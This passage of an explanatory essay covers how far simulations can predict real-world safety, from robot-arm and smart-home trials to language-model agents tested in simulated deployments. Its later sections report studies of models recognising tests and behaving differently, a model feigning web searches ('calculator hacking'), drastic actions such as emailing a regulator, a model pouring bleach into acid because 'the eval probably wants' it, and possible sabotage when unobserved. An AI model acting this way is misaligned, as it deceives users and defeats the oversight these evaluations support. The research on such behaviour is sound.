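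They also collected error rates. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one estimate was that they would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 1 to 2 per cent of drugs administered in hospitals had a dose error. About 11 per cent of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. These figures make it hard to defend a chance of error below one in a thousand for a complicated argument that nobody else has checked. They are a poor guide to any particular simulator, though, since many mistakes don't change the conclusion. If someone has measured how often machines that passed in the same simulator later failed in reality, that rate is a better guide.

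The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. One safety study for a collider in New York put the risk of a disaster involving an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the study's limit. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their new limit on the risk was lower still, at one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument for safety therefore doesn't mean that the thing is dangerous, and the risk if the model is unsound needs a separate estimate. For a robot, a reasonable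 starting point is the accident record of similar machines, since the engineer would use that without a simulator.

Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. Two simulators built on the same physics software aren't independent, because a mistake in that software would affect both.

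Trials of the real machine can reduce the doubt more directly. Suppose the robot works 3,000 real shifts without hitting anyone. If the simulator were unsound and the real risk were one in a thousand per shift, the chance of this would be only 5 per cent, so the probability that the simulator is unsound falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.5 in a million, which no number of simulated shifts could achieve. The result depends little on the one-in-a-thousand guess, because a much higher risk would almost certainly have caused a collision during the trial, and a much lower one would add little to the total. Whatever risk the engineer assigns to the unsound case, the total after the trial is at most about 2.2 in a million, or about 14 in a million if the engineer had started with a 10 per cent chance that the simulator was unsound.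 These figures apply only if the trial shifts resemble the robot's future shifts. If the simulator's flaw concerns wet floors and the floors were dry throughout the trial, the 3,000 shifts provide no evidence about that flaw.

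## Trials of the same machine in simulation and in the real world

The engineer in the previous section had to guess how likely the simulator was to be wrong. Researchers can measure a simulator's errors by running the same controller in simulation and on a real machine, and several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with robot arms. Their results address three questions: whether simulation shows which of several controllers is best, whether it gives the right success rate, and whether a controller that passes a particular test in simulation will pass it in reality. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

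### Which controller is best

A robot's controller, which researchers call a policy, is a program that turns camera images, and usually an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl", into movements.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested eight policies without using a robot. Their simulator is a neural network that learned from videos of robot arms. Given the latest camera images and the policy's next movement, it generates the images that the cameras should show next, and the policy responds to those. The researchers started it from photographs of real trials in RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at many sites. They generated 4,186 videos, and an AI model scored the robot's progress in each from 0 to 5. The policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena's real-world leaderboard. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly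 on a rising straight line.)

The AI judge gave credit for whatever the robot had achieved before the generated video went wrong, for example because an object vanished, so these scores are not success rates. When the judge gave only a pass or a fail, the agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting photographs to show places such as mine tunnels and spacecraft, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could test robots for such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, so the result shows only that new surroundings hardly changed the simulated ranking, and nobody has checked that ranking in a real mine.

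In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo in a similar way and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. They tested eight versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics software on a two-armed robot, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether the robot succeeded in each eight-second video. The simulated results ranked the eight versions accurately, although the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. For the best version, the videos also predicted that extra toys on the table would harm performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most, and real trials confirmed this order.

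*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a physics engine instead. The system turns a video of a real scene into a simulated one with solid objects. Over seven tasks and five policies, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.911. To measure how serious the ranking mistakes were, *SimFoundry* compared each policy with those that simulation had wrongly ranked above or below it, and took the largest difference in real success rate. This averaged 1.8 percentage points, so when simulation put two policies in the wrong order, they were usually almost equally good in reality.

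*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong correlations for generated videos of tasks with rope and piles of small objects, as does *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) for rooms reconstructed from panoramic photographs. The evidence that simulation can rank policies is good, but nearly all of it comes from people testing their own simulators on their own tasks, and a good ranking on one set of tasks and policies doesn't guarantee a good ranking on another. Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in a rival simulator, PolaRiS, and got much worse results. On one task, the policy with the lowest real success rate (68 per cent) had the highest rate in PolaRiS. However, they skipped a short round of extra training in the simulator that improves PolaRiS's correlations. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026)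 cites a study of three simulators with 1,115 real trials, in which the older simulator SIMPLER agreed only weakly with the real ranking, although its developers had found good agreement.

### How often it succeeds

Hickok built a simulated copy of the SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost about 120 to 150 dollars. The arm's tasks include putting household objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Five controllers with no prior data from the real set-up then attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality. One was an agent that used the language model GPT-6.1 Sol to write code for moving the arm and used another of the five controllers, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

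| Controller | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The five controllers rank in the same order in simulation and in the real world, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Yet every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The real-world rates are uncertain because each is based on only 45 trials (a measured 64 per cent could mean a true rate anywhere from 50 to 77), but chance alone would not produce five differences this large in the same direction.

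Hickok's advice to read a simulated success rate as an upper bound on the real one fits this simulator, but it isn't a general rule. In *SimFoundry*, a policy called π0 succeeded at stacking dishes in 100 per cent of real trials and 34 per cent of simulated ones. In the same simulator, success rates were too high for clearing a table. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 8 per cent of real trials and 28 per cent of simulated ones, and π0 succeeded in none of the real trials and 12 per cent of the simulated ones.

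On the dish-stacking task, the correlation between simulated and real rates was still 0.88. This is possible because correlation ignores the scale on which each set of rates is measured. It equals exactly 1 whenever

simulated rate = a + b × real rate

for any fixed a and any positive b. If three policies really succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, one simulator could give 2, 5 and 8 per cent and another 82, 85 and 88, and both would have a perfect correlation. For dish-stacking there were only three policies. Their real rates were 100, 100 and 40 per cent, and their simulated rates were 34, 64 and 0. The weakest policy came last both times, and this alone accounts for most of the correlation. It hides the fact that simulation put a 30-point gap between two policies that never failed in reality.

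On the SO-101, simulated and real success rates differed by 21 points on average, but the difference varied between controllers. Subtracting 21 points from each simulated rate would still leave three of the five controllers wrong by 10 to 12 points. An engineer who wants the real success rate of a new controller therefore needs real trials of that controller, even if the simulator ranks controllers perfectly.

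Success rates in simulation and in reality sometimes agree. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, trained a policy to pick up objects. It succeeded in 79.9 per cent of simulated trials and in 70 to 83 per cent of trials on four real robots. A rival policy scored 20.9 per cent in simulation and 25 per cent in reality. However, the simulated scenes did not copy the real ones, and the researchers had deliberately given up realism for speed and variety. The match could come from errors that happened to cancel, such as harder objects and easier physics, so it gives little reason to expect agreement on a different task.

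### Whether one particular pass survives

A maker who approves a robot for work because it passed a simulated test is relying on that result to hold in the real world. Researchers rarely measure whether such results do, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written programs for machines.

By a rough count, the five controllers in Hickok's paired trials passed 126 simulated trials between them, and the real arm failed on the same layout in 57 of these (45 per cent). Simulated failures were a much more reliable guide, since the real arm succeeded in only 10 of the 99. This makes simulation more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues used it to look for faults by generating hazardous scenes. In one video the robot, told to grab a block quickly, touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a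 laptop on a pair of scissors. When they set up both scenes with real props, the robot made the same mistakes.

Some reversals can occur by chance, even with a perfect simulator. If a robot drops a cup in half of all attempts, purely at random, a perfect simulator could not predict which attempts will fail, and half of its passes would be followed by real failures. An equal number of its failures would be followed by real successes. On the SO-101, 57 simulated passes were followed by real failures and 10 simulated failures by real successes, so randomness can explain only a small part of the difference between simulated and real results.

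The judgement of whether a trial succeeded may also be wrong. Li and colleagues tested thirteen AI systems that decide from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it recognised) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Lights that were still on

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, made single passes the subject of their study. They define false clearance risk as

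false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

The vertical bar means "given that". The risk refers to one stated property, checked at one stated moment on one kind of equipment. Zhan and colleagues insist that anyone who changes one of these has to measure the risk again.

Zhan and colleagues ran the same commands in SimuHome, a simulated smart home, and in a real home with smart lights and door sensors. They used a camera to check whether a light was really on or off. Before each session, they tested that the camera could distinguish the two states, requiring a difference in brightness at least twenty times the normal flicker. They threw out sessions that failed their checks, for example because of fading light at dusk. If the camera's evidence was missing, they recorded no verdict instead of assuming agreement.

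All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, the result depended on what the researchers checked and when. The camera showed 42 brief failures, in which a lamp was still lit when checked up to a quarter of a second after the command to turn it off. The software reported the wrong state in 20 trials. A check that the command had been reported complete failed in all 240. Once the lights had settled, none of the 240 trials failed. By the rule of three from the previous section, this puts the risk of a failure after settling below about 1.3 per cent, if the trials were independent.

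For someone who only wants the lights off when they leave, the simulator was therefore right every time. The 42 failures matter for a program that checks the result after a tenth of a second and acts on it. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because failure is harmless, and they worry about equipment such as a heater on a smart plug, which may be running with nobody watching. The quarter-second delay would hardly matter for a heater either. A more worrying case was a television whose reported state stayed wrong for at least 160 seconds after someone switched it on by other means.

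Similar failures appeared when an AI agent chose the commands itself. All 32 of its trials passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 12 failures at the moment of the check, again only for commands to turn lights off.

### A second simulator, and a forecast of failures

Zhan and colleagues ran 160 of the light trials through a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES. It runs in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials with a shorter delay. On the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, including on 21 trials that passed in both simulators but had failed in front of the camera. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk only from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent, and only because a quarter of the trials could not be assessed. The two simulators came from different developers but missed the same failures, so their agreement added no confidence.

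Real measurements were more useful. Zhan and colleagues used 1,070 passes, each with its real outcome, to estimate the risk for each kind of case, such as turning a light off and checking it by camera. If k of n passes failed in reality, the estimated risk was

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

The added halves keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few trials. Five failures out of five give 92 per cent, and none out of thirty gives 1.6 per cent. The researchers then held these estimates fixed and used them to forecast failures in an arrangement where a door sensor switches on a lamp, which they had not yet measured on real equipment. For these tests, the original passes came from the home's real control software running with virtual devices, rather than from SimuHome.

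Each forecast's score was its squared error, so lower is better. In all eleven sessions, the forecast beat a simpler one that ignored which property was being checked. In the last eight sessions, the forecast scored 0.088 and the simpler one 0.200, while treating each pass as 99 per cent safe scored 0.317. But a plain table of each device's usual response time scored 0.034 and did best in seven of those eight sessions. Six of the eight produced the same twelve outcomes, so together the eight are weaker evidence than eight independent tests. All the forecasts concern one home. At two other sites, the reported and settled states never failed, because the equipment there waits for the device to confirm a change before reporting it.

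False clearances can therefore be predictable, at least where they have a regular cause. The prediction came from trials on real equipment, and where someone had measured each device directly, that measurement usually did better than the prediction.

### Where the gaps came from

Several of these gaps come from errors in the simulated objects' masses and sizes, which better values would remove. The real plastic bin in Hickok's tests was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of the nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were simulated at 70 to 90 per cent of their real size.

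Other gaps came from events that the simulator left out or made up. In the generated Veo videos, a new object sometimes appeared while the gripper was handling another. In the real smart home, opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of 40. Measuring positions or weights more precisely would not fix either problem, because the modeller first has to know that such events happen.

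The brief light failures came from when the measurements were taken. The way trials are timed can also hide a problem, both in simulation and in the real world. In Hickok's tests, the time limit was paused while the language model ran, both in simulation and on the real arm. The agent took a median of 197 seconds per real trial, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone. Comparing the simulated and real results would not show that the agent is too slow for a job where people or objects keep moving.

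Limited physical precision did affect the results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from apparently the same starting position, because its policy is sensitive to slight changes in lighting or object position. To allow for this, they ran 20 simulated trials from points within a two-centimetre square around each real starting position and averaged the results. Such sensitivity makes single trials hard to predict, but neither it nor chance can explain why all five controllers did worse on the real SO-101.

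None of the gaps that the researchers traced to a cause came from a lack of atomic precision or from the limits on computation described earlier. Most of them could be fixed, but only after the real trials had exposed them.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues propose a way to combine the two kinds of trial, which they call SureSim. The engineer simulates many layouts, picks some of them at random, and tries those on the real robot as well. The estimate of the real success rate is then

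average simulated score over all layouts + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired layouts

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated layouts. An engineer also tries 60 of those layouts in reality, and on these the robot succeeds in 75 per cent of the simulated trials and 55 per cent of the real ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 20 points on these layouts, so the estimated real success rate across all 1,000 is 80 − 20 = 60 per cent. The real trials alone would have given an estimate of 55 per cent. The combined estimate is higher because the simulation shows that the 60 layouts happened to be harder than average.

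A constant error in the simulator does no harm here, since the second term removes it. What matters is how much the difference between the real and simulated scores varies from one layout to the next. Even with unlimited simulation, the method beats real trials alone only if this difference varies less than the real scores do, which requires

correlation > (spread of simulated scores) / (2 × spread of real scores)

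If the two spreads are equal, the correlation must be above 0.5. It is measured across layouts for a single policy, and a simulator can rank policies almost perfectly even when this correlation is lower.

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, on the other objects. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials to 60 real ones narrowed the range of uncertainty around the average score from 0.187 to 0.160. Achieving this with real trials alone would have taken about 82, so the simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly a quarter.

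For a second policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about a fifth. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving. The simulator's results apparently reflected which positions were hard, but not which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones.

Extra simulation also stops helping quite soon. In the four-position test, the gains levelled off after about 500 simulated trials, because the remaining uncertainty came from having only 60 real ones. The method guards against false confidence because its range of uncertainty is never narrower than the real trials justify. But the real trials must be a random sample of the conditions the robot will meet, including wet floors.

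The method works much better for estimating a success rate of 60 per cent than the rate of a rare accident. If a warehouse robot hits nobody in 60 paired shifts, in simulation or in reality, the average correction is zero. But by the rule of three, the simulator could still be wrong about collisions in up to 5 per cent of shifts.

### What vehicle regulators require

Regulators of automated vehicles already have to decide when to accept simulated evidence. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a test track. Manufacturers must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

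The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, goes into more detail and closely resembles United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving. Manufacturers must show what their simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. They must also identify which inputs most affect the results and estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and in the model itself. The assessment then sets the limits within which the simulation can count as evidence. Neither regulation sets a single acceptable error for all simulations, which is sensible because different errors matter when a car follows a lane and when it brakes for a child.

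The robot trials suggest that assessors should be careful about how manufacturers demonstrate agreement between simulation and the real world. Simulated and measured braking distances can be highly correlated even if every simulated distance is too short, so an assessor needs the errors themselves. It would also help to know how many scenarios that passed in simulation failed on the track. Zhan and colleagues name a 2020 study by Daniel Fremont and colleagues as the closest precedent for their own count of false clearances. That study took test scenarios for a self-driving car from simulation to a real test track.

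## Tests of AI agents in simulated deployments

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model such as GPT or Claude to process text and select actions, which it carries out through software tools, such as editing a file or sending an email. Anyone with the software can copy the agent exactly, so a simulation can test the same agent that people will use. This is an advantage over testing a robot arm in simulation, because the arm has parts that must be weighed and that wear out. A model's output is partly random, so two runs can differ, but a tester can measure this variation by running the agent many times.

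The hard part of simulating a deployment is imitating everything the agent will deal with, including the people who give it instructions, the websites and databases it uses, rare events, and the consequences of its mistakes. A lack of physical precision seldom limits these tests. The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

### Replaying real conversations

Simulated deployments can be made more realistic by reusing real conversations, as OpenAI did in a study from July 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that people had held with an earlier ChatGPT model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such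 as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies with each fault to forecast how common that fault would be after release. They then ran the same checks on real conversations with the released model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

For faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecasts got the direction of change right 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these faults. On those, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual test, which is little better than chance.

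The forecasts of actual rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. They had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, although, as in the robot trials, forecasts can correlate highly with real results and still be consistently off. The researchers fixed their forecasts for the model GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 faults, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which faults those will be.

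The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the live service's. They corrected it after real use had exposed the fault, as happened with the robot arms.

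Rare failures are harder to detect, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate to account for that selection. But old conversations may never require abilities that earlier models lacked.

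### Imitating tools

A chat reply often depends on little outside the conversation, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files and online services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tool results. They then showed a judge, also a language model, a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one.

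At first the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5 per cent, almost exactly chance. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator partly against this judge, which was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might still detect a difference.

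### Signs that a model suspects a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating it, and for thoughts about how its work would be checked.

| Sign | Real use | Traditional tests |
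|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning considers how its work is checked | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

Models could often recognise traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is strong evidence that replaying real conversations removes most of these clues. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had held itself, and a new model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

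### Whether the task or the environment gives the test away

Researchers can't replay conversations about a job that models don't yet do. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and invents tool results for the model under test. They built an environment around Petri that imitates Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

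To find out how models could tell they were being tested, the researchers collected records of their own staff's everyday work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had models redo them in the simulated environment. If a model can distinguish the real records from these reruns, the environment must be revealing the test, since the tasks are the same. If it can distinguish only the sabotage scenarios from real work, the clue is probably the task.

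Souly and colleagues showed models a rerun and a real record and asked them to pick out the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because all the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw reruns of its own work. Even so, every model found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. The task was therefore the main remaining clue, and better tool results would not hide it.

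Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not invalidate the test, since the model would be just as suspicious if given the same task in a real job. That is reasonable for the first such job. Once models do this work every day, they may become less suspicious, and a test of suspicious models would no longer represent them. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but warns that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident of not being caught.

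### Running tests inside real software

In September 2026 two of the same researchers, Souly and Robert Kirk, helped to test a more direct approach. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the model under test inside software that coders use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that the model's standing instructions and list of tools matched those in real use. Another model still simulated the user and the tool results.

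The model under test compared a test transcript with a real one, and the score was how often it ranked the test as more realistic. A score of 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. The real software raised the score from 9 to 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the other four models scored above 3 per cent. These were tests for misbehaviour rather than everyday tasks, which probably explains why they scored so much lower than the institute's reruns.

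A second technique used extra computing power at each step of the test. The simulator drafted several versions of its next message, a copy of the model under test criticised them, and the simulator continued with the version the copy rated most realistic. This raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 10 to 26 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 1 to 6 per cent.

Making the tests more realistic also changed which misbehaviour appeared. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were placed inside routine work, whereas it had refused in the cruder tests, where the harm was explicit. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. Much of its earlier misbehaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests left out the blunt situations that had prompted it. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

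How realistic a test seems also depends on the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether online services such as GitHub were simulated. Every service was simulated, but all the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that services were real than that they were simulated. Many runs contained both statements. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and the other models in less than 10 per cent.

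### Does suspicion make a model safer?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one task, a laboratory robot is told to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task came in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Across all the models, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent with the simulated arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2 to 80 per cent. The chat test was therefore a poor predictor of how this model would behave even in another simulation of the same task.

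DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Alt notes that if this pattern holds more generally, simulations will underestimate how often models act unsafely in real use.

The correlation can't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour. Models suspected a test in 19 per cent of the episodes that required a single answer but only 6 per cent of those that required step-by-step control, and they were much safer in single-answer episodes anyway. Even if suspicion had no effect, these differences could produce nearly the gap that Alt found. For example, models might be unsafe in 18 per cent of single-answer episodes and 75 per cent of step-by-step ones, whether or not they suspected a test. With those rates of suspicion, and twice as many single-answer episodes as step-by-step ones,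 26 per cent of the episodes in which models suspected a test would be unsafe, compared with 39 per cent of the rest.

Noticing the hazard could also lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse, since bleach beside acid looks like something a tester would set up. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the bleach into the acid.

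An experiment that changes only the model's belief about whether it is in a simulation would be better evidence. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, tried something close to this in a simulated vending-machine business. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Reality* that a model behaved worse when they told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Petersson compared this with people killing characters in video games, which worries nobody because people can tell a game from real life, but he would not bet that models always can.

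### How suspicion distorts a measured risk

If suspicion does affect behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour in a test is

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

where s is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it is not, and is suspicious in 90 per cent of test runs. The test then gives a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the model is almost never suspicious in real use, its real rate is ten times higher. As with any other way for a simulator to be unsound, more simulated runs would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

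A simulated floor with too much grip also misleads an engineer, but the error doesn't change the real floor. Once she has measured that floor, she can correct the simulator for the next robot. Someone testing AI models may have to start again with each one, because a flaw in the simulation that one model overlooks may be obvious to its successor. The false clearance risk measured for one model may therefore be too low for the next. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes may also make it better at recognising the test.

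### A simulated shop and a real one

The best-documented comparison between a simulated and a real deployment involves a vending business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave models 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day to run. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' emails, but a formula calculated customer purchases from each product's usual sales, adjusted for price, day of the week, season, weather and the variety on offer. Prices that were too high reduced sales, but the simulated customers never asked for a discount.

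Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a final average of 2,218 dollars in cash and stock over five runs, compared with 844 dollars for a person who tried the task once. But the model was unreliable, and its worst run ended with 476 dollars. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

For about a month in 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Latent Space, they used almost the same code as in the simulation, replacing the simulated parts. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods through the office messaging system. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, which started a craze. The agent bought many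 metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest fall in value. Petersson told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that the main difference from the simulation was that customers could talk to the agent.

The comparison between the simulation and the real shop was not a controlled experiment. The two Claude models were different versions, there was only one real shop, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed making the agent misbehave. The agent also made mistakes that the customers didn't cause, such as telling people to pay into an account that didn't exist. The simulation had shown that agents could lose track of reality, but it could not reveal that they gave in easily to bargaining, because nobody in it bargained.

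Later shops appear to have shared this weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users, all at AI companies or similar firms. None had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help. During a one-dollar "happy hour", one agent offered a customer $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked for a thousand of these and received $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent later asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders from the happy hour.

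Real customers look for an agent's weaknesses and keep exploiting the ones they find. An agent's past error rate is therefore a poor guide to its future one, because a mistake that is rare among ordinary customers can become common once customers tell each other about it. In the formula, each customer's purchase depended on factors such as the price and the weather, but not on what the agent had recently given away.

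Experience from real shops did help. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December. The agent now ran on newer models, had better tools, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Andon Labs also used what it had learned to improve the simulation, and the second version includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. But the real customers' behaviour had also changed by then. Anthropic's staff had mostly stopped pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks, such as proposing a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent was ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

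## Safety proofs that depend on a model of the world

Tests can cover only some of the situations that an AI system will meet. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing is not enough for systems that could do great harm, particularly if people or other AI systems are looking for their weaknesses. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that a system's actions are safe. An action's effects depend on the world around it, so the proof has to rely on a model of that world.

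### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

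Suppose an AI system plans routes for a warehouse robot. The world model describes how the robot moves and what the people around it might do. The specification could require that the robot have less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anyone during a shift. The robot uses a planned route only if the verifier first proves that the route meets this limit in the model.

The verifier can check each plan the AI system produces, so nobody has to understand how the system works. A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore supply both the plan and the proof.

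Writing the specification can be difficult. "Do not hit anyone" is fairly clear for a robot, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained simulators whose workings nobody can inspect, such as the video generators that robot researchers use, rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the basic laws of physics rank higher still. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why good predictions are not enough for a safety argument. The argument also needs a list of the model's assumptions, a limit on its error and a description of the conditions in which it works. A learned model may associate poor visibility with more collisions, but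 it usually comes without this information.
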